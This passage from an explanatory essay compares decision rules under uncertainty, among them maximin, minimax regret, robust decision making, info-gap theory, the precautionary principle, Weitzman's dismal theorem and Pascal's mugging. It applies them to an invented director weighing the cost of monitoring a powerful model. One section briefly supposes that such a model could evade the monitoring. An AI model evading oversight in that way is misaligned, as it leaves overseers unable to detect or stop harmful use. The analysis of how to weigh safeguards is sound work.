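| Monitoring | 2 | 2 | 502 |
| No monitoring | 0 | 500 | 500 |

### Rules that need no probabilities

Under the worst-case rule, or maximin, she chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is a loss of $502bn with the monitoring and $500bn without it, so she should reject the monitoring.

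This result is odd for a rule with a reputation for extreme caution, and the rule would give the same result for any defence that costs money and sometimes fails completely. A homeowner who followed it would never buy a smoke alarm, because the house might burn down while the battery was flat, and she would then have lost the price of the alarm as well. People who appeal to the precautionary principle presumably want a different rule.

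The rule makes more sense in games against an intelligent opponent, for which John von Neumann proposed it. Abraham Wald later extended it to uncertainty in general. If attackers know exactly which attacks the monitoring misses and can always switch to them, every attack will get through, the $2bn will buy nothing, and the director would be right to refuse. The 40% coverage figure depends on attackers being less well informed than that.

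Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule, from 1951, compares each option with the best a decision-maker could have done in the same state of the world. If she buys the monitoring, her regret is at most $2bn, its price. If she does not, and an attack occurs that it would have stopped, her regret is $498bn. Under the rule, she should choose the option with the smaller maximum regret, which is the monitoring.

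This is closer to how most people would think about the problem, but the rule would justify far too much spending. It doesn't depend on how likely an attack is or how many attacks the monitoring stops. The director would get the same answer if the monitoring stopped one attack in a million, at any price below $250bn a year.

Great Britain has used this rule to decide how much electricity capacity to buy. In 2015 National Grid, which ran the system, had to recommend an amount for the winter of 2019–20 without knowing how demand or renewable supply would develop. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (Zachary, 2016) examines the calculation. In each of 19 scenarios, National Grid counted a cost of £49,000 a year for every megawatt of capacity and £17,000 for every megawatt-hour of unmet demand. It recommended 47.9 gigawatts.

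Zachary shows that two extreme scenarios, one with low demand and one with cold weather, determined this number. The other 17 could have changed a good deal without affecting it. This did no harm, because giving all 19 scenarios equal probability leads to nearly the same answer, 48.0 gigawatts. But a decision of that size depended on how somebody had defined two minor variants of the main scenarios.

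Zachary also points out that the rule's preference between two options can depend on a third. Suppose a supplier offers the director a different defence for $3bn a year. It would stop exactly the attacks that the monitoring misses and no others, and she can afford only one of the two. Her regrets, in billions of dollars, are now:

| | No attack | Attack the monitoring would stop | Attack it would miss | Greatest regret |
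|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 2 | 0 | 499 | 499 |
| New defence | 3 | 501 | 0 | 501 |
| Neither | 0 | 498 | 497 | 498 |

She should now buy neither the monitoring nor the new defence, although nothing about the monitoring has changed and the new defence ranks last. A colleague who wanted to stop the monitoring could do so by adding another proposal to the agenda.

### Adding and removing states

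People can also change the answer by editing the list of states. Under the worst-case rule, a supporter of the monitoring can add a $600bn attack that it would stop. The worst outcome is then $600bn without the monitoring and $502bn with it, so the rule favours the monitoring. An opponent can reverse the answer by adding a $700bn attack that the monitoring would miss. Either side can keep reversing it by adding a larger attack, however unlikely.

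Minimax regret is harder to manipulate by adding new disasters to the list, because one attack that the monitoring could stop is enough to get the monitoring approved. An opponent would have to persuade the meeting to remove that attack from the list.

A director who dislikes both rules might use the old principle of insufficient reason, which gives every state the same probability. With a one-third chance for each state, the expected loss is about $169bn with the monitoring and $333bn without it. But this assumes a two-thirds chance of attack every year, only because two of the three states in the table are attacks. If a colleague divides "no attack" into 366 states, according to how many rainy days the year has, the chance of attack falls to about 0.5% and the expected loss becomes lower without the monitoring.

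In *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, Maskin (1979) works out which conditions each rule meets. The worst-case rule gives the same answer however anyone splits the states. The equal-odds rule's answer can change when the states are split, but it stays the same if someone adds states in which every option does equally well.

Maskin also restates a theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz. If a rule's answer does not depend on how people split the states, its ranking of two options does not depend on what else is on offer, and it meets a few milder conditions, then it can depend only on the best and worst outcome of each option. Doing nothing has a smaller loss than the monitoring on both, 0 against 2 at best and 500 against 502 at worst, so no such rule can favour the monitoring. Minimax regret favours it only by violating the condition about other options.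 To justify the monitoring while keeping these conditions, the director has to say something about how likely an attack is.

### Rules that use a range of probabilities

Suppose the director and her staff can agree only that the chance of attack lies between 0.1% and 5% a year. The expected losses, in billions of dollars, are:

| | If the chance is 0.1% | If the chance is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 2.3 | 17 |
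| No monitoring | 0.5 | 25 |

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) analyse a rule for this situation. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected result under every probability she considers possible, then chooses the option whose worst expected result is best. Under this rule, the director compares the worst expected results, $17bn and $25bn, and buys the monitoring.

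An experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961 shows why someone might choose this way. In one version, an urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $10 for drawing a black ball than for drawing a red one, but would also rather win it for "red or yellow" than for "black or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that black is likelier than red and the second implies the reverse. The maxmin rule fits both, because there are certainly 40 black balls but possibly no red ones, and red and yellow together certainly make 80 while black and yellow may make only 40.

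In the invented example, both options look worst at 5%, the top of the range, so only the top matters. Under this rule, the director should buy the monitoring whenever the top is above 1%. If nine experts put the chance below 0.5% and a tenth says 5%, the director should buy it because of the tenth expert's estimate alone. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object that rules like this give extreme views too much power and ignore moderate ones. The staff could exploit this by consulting one more pessimistic expert.

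The same caution counts against the monitoring if its coverage is uncertain. At a 5% chance of attack, the monitoring must stop at least 8% of attacks to justify its price. If the range for coverage extends below 8%, the rule leads her to reject it.

Hurwicz proposed a compromise in which the decision-maker puts some weight on the worst case and the rest on the best. If the weight on the worst case is w, the director compares these two figures:

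- with the monitoring: 17w + 2.3(1 − w)
- without it: 25w + 0.5(1 − w)

The monitoring is the better choice when w is above about 0.18. The weight expresses how pessimistic she is, and the theory does not determine what it should be. Choosing a weight here also amounts to choosing a probability. A weight of 0.18 has the same effect as a single probability of about 1%, which is 18% of the way from 0.1% to 5%.

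She can also apply minimax regret to the range. If she buys the monitoring and the chance is only 0.1%, she wastes $1.8bn. If she doesn't buy it and the chance is 5%, she loses $8bn. The second loss is larger, so she should buy the monitoring. With these numbers, the rule amounts to comparing the midpoint of the range, 2.55%, with the break-even probability.

Each of the three rules therefore amounts to choosing a point in the range and checking whether it is above 1%. For the director's range of 0.3% to 3%, all three would still favour the monitoring, provided her Hurwicz weight is above 0.26.

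### Robust decision making

The analysts Lempert and Popper trace robust decision making to work at RAND in the early 1990s on problems such as climate change and the end of communism in eastern Europe. Its users propose strategies that might do reasonably well in many different futures, then use a computer to look for futures in which those strategies fail. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) presents this as a way to use computing to improve decisions without improving predictions.

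Mogensen and Thorstad describe how Robalino and Lempert applied the method to climate policy in 2000 to find out when governments should subsidise energy-efficient technology as well as taxing carbon.

1. They built a simulation in which many different energy users make choices that affect the economy and one another's later choices.
2. They picked three policies to compare: a tax, a subsidy, and both together.
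3. They used data and theory to set a plausible range for each uncertain input. There were far too many combinations to run, so a search algorithm chose 1,611 to represent them.
4. They found the five inputs that mattered most, varied those, and measured each policy's regret in every future.
5. They looked for what the successful futures had in common. The combined policy could beat the tax alone if users had different preferences and if the technology either improved with scale or taught people about itself as they adopted it.

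Last, the analysts search all the combinations for counterexamples, which may lead them to revise the policies or the futures and start again.

The director could do a small version by hand. Let the chance of attack be 0.1%, 0.5%, 2% or 5%, and let coverage be 20%, 40% or 60%. The monitoring's expected benefit minus its cost, in billions of dollars a year, is then:

| Chance of attack | Coverage 20% | Coverage 40% | Coverage 60% |
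|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −1.9 | −1.8 | −1.7 |
| 0.5% | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| 2% | 0 | +2.0 | +4.0 |
| 5% | +3.0 | +8.0 | +13.0 |

Whatever its coverage, the monitoring loses money in the top two rows and pays for itself in the bottom row, so she should spend her remaining time on the chance of attack. She might also look for a cheaper option. If engineers could watch only the model's most dangerous work for $0.5bn a year and still stop 25% of attacks, the break-even probability would fall to 0.4%. She would then rerun the comparison with that option included.

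The method is less convincing when she has to make the final choice. Suppose she accepts a regret of up to $1bn. The monitoring passes in 8 of the 12 futures and doing nothing passes in 7. If a colleague adds a row for a 0.2% chance of attack, the monitoring still passes in 8, but doing nothing passes in 10. If she raises the limit to $2bn, the monitoring passes in every future, because her regret from buying it can never exceed its price.

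Counting futures treats them as equally likely, which brings back the probabilities the method was supposed to avoid. This is one of Mogensen and Thorstad's main concerns. The same problem arises if she counts probabilities instead of futures, because the result depends on how she measures the range. If she measures the range from 0.1% to 5% in percentage points, 82% of it lies above the break-even probability of 1%. If she measures it in multiples, 59% of it lies below break-even, because the tenfold step from 0.1% to 1% counts for more than the fivefold step from 1% to 5%. It is hard to say which measure is right. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the probabilities in a range need not be rival guesses at one true number, in which case measuring the range does not assign odds to them. They admit that this reply does not work for futures, since exactly one future will happen.

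They also use an analogy with elections to argue that "good enough" should count for more than "best". Suppose the monitoring is the best option in 60% of futures and doing nothing is best in the other 40%. If the supplier then offers two nearly identical versions of the monitoring, each best in 30% of futures, doing nothing would win. Counting the futures in which each option is good enough avoids this, much as letting people vote for every candidate they approve of stops two similar candidates from splitting the vote.

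### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory from his work on the reliability of machines. According to the Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, the theory's main question is how wrong the data and models can be before a decision stops giving an adequate result.

The analyst starts with a best estimate, however poor, and decides what result would be adequate. She then considers larger and larger errors in the estimate and finds, for each option, the largest range of error over which even the worst result is still adequate. This range is the option's robustness, and she chooses the most robust option. *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2001) pairs robustness with opportunity, a measure of how easily a favourable surprise could bring a windfall.

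In 2005 Ben-Haim and a group of ecologists led by Helen Regan used the theory to re-examine a decision about saving the Sumatran rhino. They asked how wrong the estimated probabilities and values could be before a different plan became the better choice. Allowing for such errors could change their recommendation.

Suppose the director's best estimate is a 0.5% chance of attack, and she wants to keep the expected loss below $14bn a year. The monitoring meets that limit until the chance reaches 4%, while doing nothing meets it only until 2.8%, so the monitoring is more robust even though it looks like a waste of money at her best estimate. If she sets the limit at $4bn, the monitoring fails at about 0.67% and doing nothing at 0.8%, so she should do nothing. The answer changes at a limit of $5bn, the expected loss of both options at the break-even probability, so whoever sets the limit can determine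 which option the rule favors.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, a longtime critic of info-gap decision theory, argues in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (2010) that its robustness model is a simple case of Wald's worst-case rule, applied around an estimate. His main objection is to starting from that estimate. One plan might work only if the true chance is within two percentage points of the estimate, while another might fail only in a narrow band one point away. Info-gap theory favours the first plan, even though that plan fails almost everywhere, because the theory ranks plans by how far the estimate can be wrong before they first fail. That may be sensible if the estimate is roughly right, but under severe uncertainty the estimate could be far off.

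Ben-Haim (2012) distinguishes info-gap robustness from the worst-case rule and argues that robust choices sometimes also have a good probability of success. An engineer with a fairly good estimate and a firm safety requirement can reasonably use info-gap theory. The director's estimate is much weaker, and nobody has given her a firm requirement to meet.

### The case for choosing one probability

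Some Bayesians would tell the director to stop comparing rules, choose the best single probability she can, and calculate with it. The philosopher John Broome gives this advice about climate policy. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, he accepts that the evidence does not settle the probabilities but still tells policymakers to "do your best with probabilities and values".

To decide whether to buy the monitoring, a Bayesian needs only her average estimate of the probability. If she thinks every value between 0.1% and 5% is equally likely, the average is 2.55%. If she instead spreads her belief evenly on a logarithmic scale, it is about 1.25%. Both averages are above the break-even probability, so she should buy the monitoring in either case, even though the choice of measure reversed the count of probabilities.

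Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person must assign a single probability to each event. Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is anywhere from 10% to 80%. Elga offers her a bet that loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not. Immediately afterwards, he offers her a second bet that wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not. If she takes both, she is certain to gain $5. But under the maxmin rule she refuses each one, because the first has an expected loss of $5 if the chance of rain is 80% and the second has an expected loss of $7.50 if it is 10%.

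She could avoid this by betting as if the chance were the midpoint of her range. Elga replies that if the evidence cannot justify an exact probability, it cannot justify an exact price for a bet either. The director has the same problem if she uses a Hurwicz weight to pick a single point in her range.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, complain that people who dislike unknown odds will sometimes avoid information. Suppose the director can pay $4 for a ticket that pays $10 if a fair coin has landed heads. Under the maxmin rule she would buy it, since its expected value is $5. Before she pays, a colleague offers to tell her whether the coin matches the answer to a yes-or-no question she knows nothing about, with heads counting as yes and tails as no. If he says it matches, heads becomes exactly as likely as "yes"; if he says it doesn't, heads becomes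 as likely as "no". Either probability could be anything from 0% to 100%. Because maxmin judges the ticket by its worst case, she would refuse it after either answer, so she would prefer not to be told.

This is a drawback for a developer that has to keep testing its models. But Al-Najjar and Weinstein also think Ellsberg's choices come from a habit that serves people well when an opponent can fix the odds. Attackers who choose their method after studying the defences are such opponents. Their criticism does not extend to minimax regret.

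Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply to Elga that his assumptions are too strong and argue that someone with a range of probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of choices. Sahlin and Weirich's reply, *Unsharp sharpness*, defends the maxmin rule in particular. Elga says in a footnote that his argument does not count against such rules if they are meant for people who are not perfectly rational. That exception covers any board deciding on a budget.

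The director can escape Elga's trap by considering her safeguards together. Under the maxmin rule, she would accept the two bets as a package because together they pay $5 whether or not it rains. A developer that approves each defence at a separate meeting is more likely to turn down two that are worth buying as a pair.

If she uses a single probability, her choices will be consistent but not necessarily well founded. She should reject the monitoring at 0.9% and buy it at 1.1%, but nobody can defend choosing one figure over the other. If she uses a range, everyone can at least see that the decision depends on which probability she assumes.

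### Matching the rule to the ignorance

| What the decision-maker has | Rule that suits it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A best estimate that has survived argument | A single probability | Whether a small change would reverse the answer |
| A range that informed people accept | Maxmin expected utility, or regret over the range if wasted money also matters | Who set the ends of the range |
| A full list of outcomes but no odds | Minimax regret | The price, the extreme cases and the other options on offer |
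| An opponent who knows every weakness and can choose freely | The worst-case rule | Whether real attackers are that capable |
| A usable model with many uncertain inputs, and time to redesign the options | Robust decision making | Which futures are included and what counts as good enough |
| A fairly good estimate and a firm limit on losses | Info-gap theory | Whether the truth could be far from the estimate |

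The director has a range of probabilities that her colleagues accept, so she should start with the maxmin rule or with minimax regret over that range. She can use a small table of possible futures to see which of her assumptions matter most. She should not use minimax regret without probabilities, because under that rule she would approve the monitoring even at a hundred times the price.

Her two remaining rules can disagree. If the range is 0.1% to 1.5%, she would adopt the monitoring under the maxmin rule because the top of the range is above 1%, but reject it under regret over the range because the midpoint, 0.8%, is below 1%. She should choose between the rules before anyone fixes the range, based on how much she minds wasting $2bn a year. Neither rule can account for a harm missing from her list, except through the probability and loss she gives the catch-all.

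## Keeping precaution within limits

If the finance director approves $2bn a year to guard against an attack nobody can describe, other departments can use the same argument. The head of facilities might ask for another $2bn a year to shield the data centres from a disaster he can't describe either. He has no evidence, but nobody can prove him wrong, and he can claim the possible loss is as large as he likes. The director needs a reason to turn him down that doesn't depend on how persuasively he and the security staff speak.

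### When a precaution is also a risk

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to justify acting before the evidence is complete. Governments adopted a weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and activists wrote in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautions even when nobody has fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity.

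The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak version but objects to a strong one, which requires regulation whenever harm to people or nature is possible, however speculative the evidence or high the cost. Regulation carries risks too, so the strong version forbids both regulating and not regulating. Slow drug approval protects patients from unsafe medicines but keeps good ones from people who need them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal.

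One of his examples is a stricter American limit on arsenic in drinking water. It would have cost more than $200m a year and saved between 5 and 112 lives, at about $2m to $40m a life. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also feared that the expense would close some local water companies, and that their customers would dig wells containing even more arsenic.

The monitoring in the invented example has the same problem, since under the strong principle the director may neither buy it nor refuse it. Someone may use an unmonitored model to cause a disaster. But monitoring gives the developer records of what its customers do with the model, and a hacker could steal those records. A false alarm could also cut off a hospital in the middle of its work.

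Defenders of precaution think Sunstein criticizes a version of it that is easy to refute. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the risks of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends even the strong principle, as a way to make firms research the dangers of their own products. That is an advantage, because a developer can test its model far more easily than the public can. But no developer could prove that its model can't lead to a disaster. If developers are to carry the burden of proof, someone has to say what evidence would be enough. One example is a search in which outsiders find no route to disaster, after showing they can find 90% of the flaws hidden to test them.

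Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. On this scale, the head of facilities could get a small grant to study the possible disaster, but not $2bn a year.

### Gardiner's conditions and Steel's tests

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to find a core version of the principle that reasonable people could accept. In 2006 he proposed using the worst-case rule, but only when four conditions hold. The monitoring does not meet all of them:

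| Gardiner's condition | The monitoring |
|---|---|
| Nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities | Meets it, since the director has only a rough range |
| People care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees | Fails, because the monitoring guarantees so little |
| The other options could have unacceptable results | Meets it, but the monitoring could have them too |
| The feared outcomes are realistic | Probably meets it, because the model's hacking skill is real |

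The monitoring would miss 60% of attacks, so it cannot guarantee that society avoids the $500bn loss. Deleting the model would come closer to a guarantee if nobody has stolen a copy, but people may care a great deal about the benefits they would lose.

Gardiner's version is most convincing for a safeguard like a cheap lock that always works. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that its conditions make the decision so easy that most other rules would lead to the same choice, so it gives little guidance for harder cases. *There is no core to precaution* goes further, arguing that no single rule or formula can capture what people mean by precaution.

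Steel's version of the precautionary principle can be adjusted to each case. Users must specify how bad the harm must be, how much evidence is enough, and which precaution follows. The precaution must also be proportionate, which Steel defines by two tests. Under the consistency test, the rule that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it. Under the efficiency test, people should prefer the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

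Suppose the director adopts a rule to take preventive steps whenever there is scientific evidence that something could cause a loss of $100bn or more. The model's measured hacking skill meets that standard. The monitoring costs $2bn a year, and nobody has evidence that it could cause a $100bn loss, so it passes the consistency test. A ten-year ban on the model might fail the test if researchers could show that it would probably cost society $100bn in lost medical progress. Steel points out that raising the standard of evidence would not always help, because evidence of a precaution's harm may meet the higher standard too.

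The efficiency test is harder for the monitoring to pass. Compared with the $0.5bn version that watches only the model's most dangerous work, full monitoring would cost $1.5bn more and stop another 15% of attacks. The extra spending breaks even at an attack probability of 1.5 / (0.15 × 500), or 2% a year. If the probability is 1.5%, full monitoring is worth more than it costs, but the cheaper version has the larger net benefit.

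A review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews warns that his approach could count the same harm two or three times. Scientists would lean towards finding danger, and regulators would then apply a cautious rule to their cautious report. This could easily happen inside a company too. If the staff double an estimated 0.3% chance to be safe, a risk committee doubles it again and the director doubles it once more, the estimate reaches 2.4%, and the director approves monitoring that she should have rejected. It is better to ask everyone for an honest estimate and add the caution once, in the decision rule.

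The reviewer also complains that Steel leaves words such as "catastrophic" vague. A figure like $100bn is arbitrary, but people can at least check whether a danger meets it.

### The dismal theorem

The economist Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, found that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can itself produce an unlimited demand for precaution. He called the result the dismal theorem. The argument goes roughly like this:

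1. People have to estimate how widely outcomes can vary from a limited number of observations, which include few disasters or none.
2. They may have underestimated that variation, so they have to give extreme outcomes more probability than the observations alone suggest. The chance of a disaster then shrinks only slowly as its size grows. Statisticians call this a fat tail.
3. The harm grows quickly, because losing the last of one's food is much worse than losing the first of one's luxuries.
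4. If the harm grows faster than the chance shrinks, each larger disaster adds more to the expected loss than the one before, and the total has no limit.

The table illustrates how much depends on how quickly the chance of an attack falls as its cost rises. Suppose an attack costing $500bn has a 1% chance this year, and consider attacks ten, a hundred and a thousand times as costly. Attacks at each step are five times less likely than at the last in the left half of the table, and twenty times less likely in the right half.

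| Loss | Chance, falling fivefold | Expected loss | Chance, falling twentyfold | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500bn | 1% | $5bn | 1% | $5bn |
| $5,000bn | 0.2% | $10bn | 0.05% | $2.5bn |
| $50,000bn | 0.04% | $20bn | 0.0025% | $1.25bn |
| $500,000bn | 0.008% | $40bn | 0.000125% | $0.6bn |

The expected losses in the right half of the table add up to no more than $10bn however far the table continues, while those in the left half grow without limit. There have been too few trillion-dollar attacks to tell which half is closer to the truth.

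Losses can't be infinite. Weitzman removes the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he ties to the value people put on the survival of civilisation. But how much people should give up to avoid a catastrophe then depends on that value, which nobody knows. He calculates that if it is 1,000 times consumption per person, people should give up 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. The same formula gives 33% if the value is 100 times consumption, and 98% if it is 10,000 times.

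He admits that his principle might "freeze all progress if taken too literally", and that he does not know how much extra caution it justifies. He advises asking, case by case, what we know that limits how bad the damage could be. For example, astronomers can track asteroids and count past collisions. Countless genetic mutations have already occurred in nature, so an altered crop is unlikely to take over the wild. He listed "runaway computer systems" among possible nightmares but thought climate change more worrying, partly because nothing like it had ever happened on Earth. That reason could now also apply to a model with an ability that no earlier system had.

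### Nordhaus's reply

The discussion draft *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) argues that the theorem holds only under very strong assumptions. One is that the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Someone who believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of a hit. Nordhaus thinks it more realistic to treat the end of consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

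The theorem also requires a very fat tail. Nordhaus looked for one in the economic records of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, which include wars, revolutions and collapses in commodity prices. Severe declines were common, but the worst ones were too rare for the theorem to apply unless people were much more averse to risk than they usually seem to be. This is useful evidence about the disasters those countries experienced, but much weaker evidence about a new kind of attack, because such an attack could hit many countries at once.

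His most useful point for the director is that the very worst outcomes, however terrible, should not affect the choice between policies if no policy could prevent them. Suppose there is a 0.01% chance this year of a $50,000bn catastrophe, an expected loss of $5bn. If the monitoring would stop 40% of such catastrophes, that alone is worth $2bn a year, enough to cover its cost. But a model capable of so much damage could probably also evade the monitoring. If the monitoring would stop only 1% of them, the benefit is $50m. Anyone who cites a larger disaster to support a safeguard therefore has to estimate again what share of such disasters the safeguard would stop.

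Nordhaus also describes a simple way to check whether rarer events would change a decision. An engineer who plans a building for the worst earthquake in 100 years can repeat the calculation for the worst in 1,000 and 10,000 years. If the design soon stops changing, she can ignore anything rarer, but if it keeps changing, the decision depends on events that nobody understands. The director could run the same check by adding rarer and larger attacks to her estimate.

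Removing the infinity does not fully answer Weitzman, because the result can still depend on where someone sets the limit. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. Nordhaus agreed that analysts should watch for such risks, and named asteroids and "robotic enslavement" among them.

### Pascal's mugging

In 2007 Yudkowsky described a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if he doesn't get it. The threat is almost certainly a lie, but if the victim multiplies the number of deaths by even a tiny probability that it is true, she should pay. Yudkowsky called this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that a small chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to believe in God. In a 2009 dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger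 persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward the next day. The mugger can make up for any drop in the probability Pascal assigns by promising a larger reward.

The head of facilities can do the same to the director. There are three well-known ways to resist him, and each has a cost.

**Bounded utility.** She can limit how bad any outcome can count as, which is also Nordhaus's answer to the asteroid. Beyond that limit, a larger threat counts no more than a smaller one. But she must then treat some very different disasters as almost equally bad. If her scale levels off at around a million deaths, she will see little value in a safeguard that reduces a disaster from a billion deaths to ten million.

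She can ignore tiny probabilities by treating any chance below, say, one in a million as zero. This lets her dismiss the mugger, but the result depends on how people divide up the risk. Suppose there are 20,000 undescribed ways to attack, each with a one in two million chance of happening this year. She would ignore every one of them, although the chance that at least one happens is about 1%, the break-even probability. A threshold is much safer if she applies it to the total probability. Even then it can be too blunt. Sunstein thinks a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves very serious attention.

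**Demanding evidence in proportion to the stakes.** The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the more people someone claims to hold the fate of, the less believable the claim should be, because very few people can ever be in that position. Under this rule, the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. But Yudkowsky later objected that someone who applied the rule strictly would still disbelieve the claim after seeing excellent evidence. Some people do make decisions that affect millions, and the developer of a widely used model may be one of them.

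For budgets, the most practical of these is a mild form of the last. If the staff raise the loss from $500bn to $5,000bn, the break-even probability falls from 1% to 0.1%. The director should then ask for the probability of a $5,000bn attack, which is presumably lower than that of a $500bn one. If it is ten times lower, the staff's case is no stronger than before.

The monitoring itself is not a case of Pascal's mugging. A 1% yearly chance is not tiny, and people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. The comparison becomes fair only if the staff justify guarding against a very unlikely loss by pointing to its size.

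### Do the unknown harms cancel out?

A sceptic might accept all this and still object that the monitoring could also lead to disasters that nobody has described. The doctors in Panama put bowls of water under the hospital beds as a precaution. If nobody can describe the harms on either side, perhaps they cancel out, and the director should count only the monitoring's known cost of $2bn.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves examines this kind of reasoning in *Cluelessness* (2016). If you help an old man across the road, you briefly hold up traffic, which changes who meets whom and eventually which children are born. One of those children might become a dictator, but the same could happen if you walked on, and you have no reason to think it more likely in one case than the other. Greaves thinks it is reasonable to let such possibilities cancel out.

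Other cases are more difficult. A charity that saves children's lives may also affect the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this will do good and that it will do harm. These arguments are about different things, so we can't assume that they balance. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. The monitoring is another example, because there are specific reasons to fear both an attack and a theft of the monitoring records, and we have to compare them.

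A measurement of a new model's capabilities is one kind of evidence that can change the result of the comparison, but the head of facilities has no such measurement. If testers find that the model can break into systems that defeated the last one, undescribed attacks become more likely. The finding also means the monitoring records are easier to steal, but it does not make every harm from the monitoring more likely to the same degree.

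Near misses can also help, if people count those the monitoring causes as well as those it catches. Suppose a trial of the monitoring catches nine serious intrusions in a year and causes one dangerous interruption at a customer's hospital. Those ten events provide little evidence about a $500bn attack, but they are a reason to doubt that the unknown harms of monitoring equal the unknown harms of going without it.

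The balance also shifts when only one of the harms is irreversible. The developer can switch off a monitoring system that turns out to be useless but cannot undo a successful attack.

Past experience seems to favour precaution as well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Steel examined supposed examples of excessive caution and found that many had led to no regulation. Others involved mild, easily reversed measures, such as an American warning label on products containing saccharin. Delays in acting on asbestos and other hazards did serious and lasting damage. But this record probably understates the harm caution does, because patients who died for lack of a drug that a company never developed are harder to identify than patients with asbestos disease.

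These lost benefits can exceed a safeguard's entire budget. Suppose the model in the invented example would help researchers find a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year, and monitoring delays it by three months. In that time, 2,500 lives would be lost. At $10m a life, the loss is $25bn, which raises the break-even probability for that year from 1% to 13.5%. If the delay is only a week, the loss is about $1.9bn and the break-even probability is about 2%. Death is irreversible too, so irreversibility largely stops favoring precaution when precaution delays treatment.

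If staff can cite attacks that nobody has described to justify a safeguard, researchers can cite undiscovered treatments to argue against it. Both groups should have to show what the model can already do. The developer can also reduce the conflict by monitoring trusted laboratories without blocking their work while staff investigate an alarm.

### Telling a safeguard from a blank cheque

The director can now put the same questions to the security staff and the head of facilities:

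| Question | Monitoring | Shield for the data centres |
|---|---|---|
| What evidence points to this danger in particular? | The model's measured hacking skill | None |
| Is there still a case if the loss has a fixed limit? | Yes, at $500bn, if the chance is above 1% | No, he raises the loss whenever someone questions the chance |
| Which step of a disaster would it block? | Harmful work on the developer's computers | He cannot say |
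| Does the rule that supports it also forbid it? | Not unless it seriously delays valuable work | Yes, since the shield might also cause an unknown disaster |
| Would a cheaper version do most of the work? | Possibly | Nobody can tell |
| What finding would make its supporters give it up? | Repeated failures against new kinds of attack, for example | None |

She can reject the shield without claiming his disaster is impossible. If he later finds evidence of a particular danger, he can bring it to her.

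She should also make the proposals that pass compete for the same money. Ten safeguards at $2bn each would cost $20bn a year, and each might look reasonable when its supporters present it alone. Some of them will probably protect against the same attacks, so buying one would make the others that overlap with it worth less.

The monitoring passes most of these tests, but the cheaper $0.5bn version is a strong alternative. If the director's range for the chance of attack is 0.3% to 3%, the maxmin rule still favours full monitoring, because it does best at 3%. Minimax regret over the same range favours the cheaper version. Its maximum regret is $0.75bn a year, compared with $1.4bn for full monitoring and $4bn for doing nothing.

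## Deciding whether to build now, wait or withdraw

So far the finance director has only considered buying a safeguard or refusing it, but she could also put the decision off for a year. By then someone may have found the attack pathway, and engineers could build a cheaper defence aimed at it. Or the staff may learn that the danger is small, and she will have saved the money. However, the attack could come while she waits.

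### The value of waiting to find out

Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied irreversible land development in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. If a planner clears a forest and later learns that it was valuable, she can't get it back, but if she keeps it and learns that it was worth little, she can still clear it. Keeping the choice open therefore has an extra value, called option value, which an ordinary calculation based on average benefits leaves out. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied a similar idea to companies in a 1994 book. A firm that builds a factory before it knows what its product will sell for can't recover the money if the price falls.

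*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) points out that delay has this value only if people learn something in the meantime.

Suppose the developer in the invented example could pay once for a safeguard, such as a rebuilt data centre, instead of paying for monitoring every year. The safeguard would stop 40% of attacks and become obsolete after year five, no matter when it was built. The chance of a successful attack is either 0.2% or 5% a year. The director thinks the two figures are equally likely, and she will know in a year which is right.

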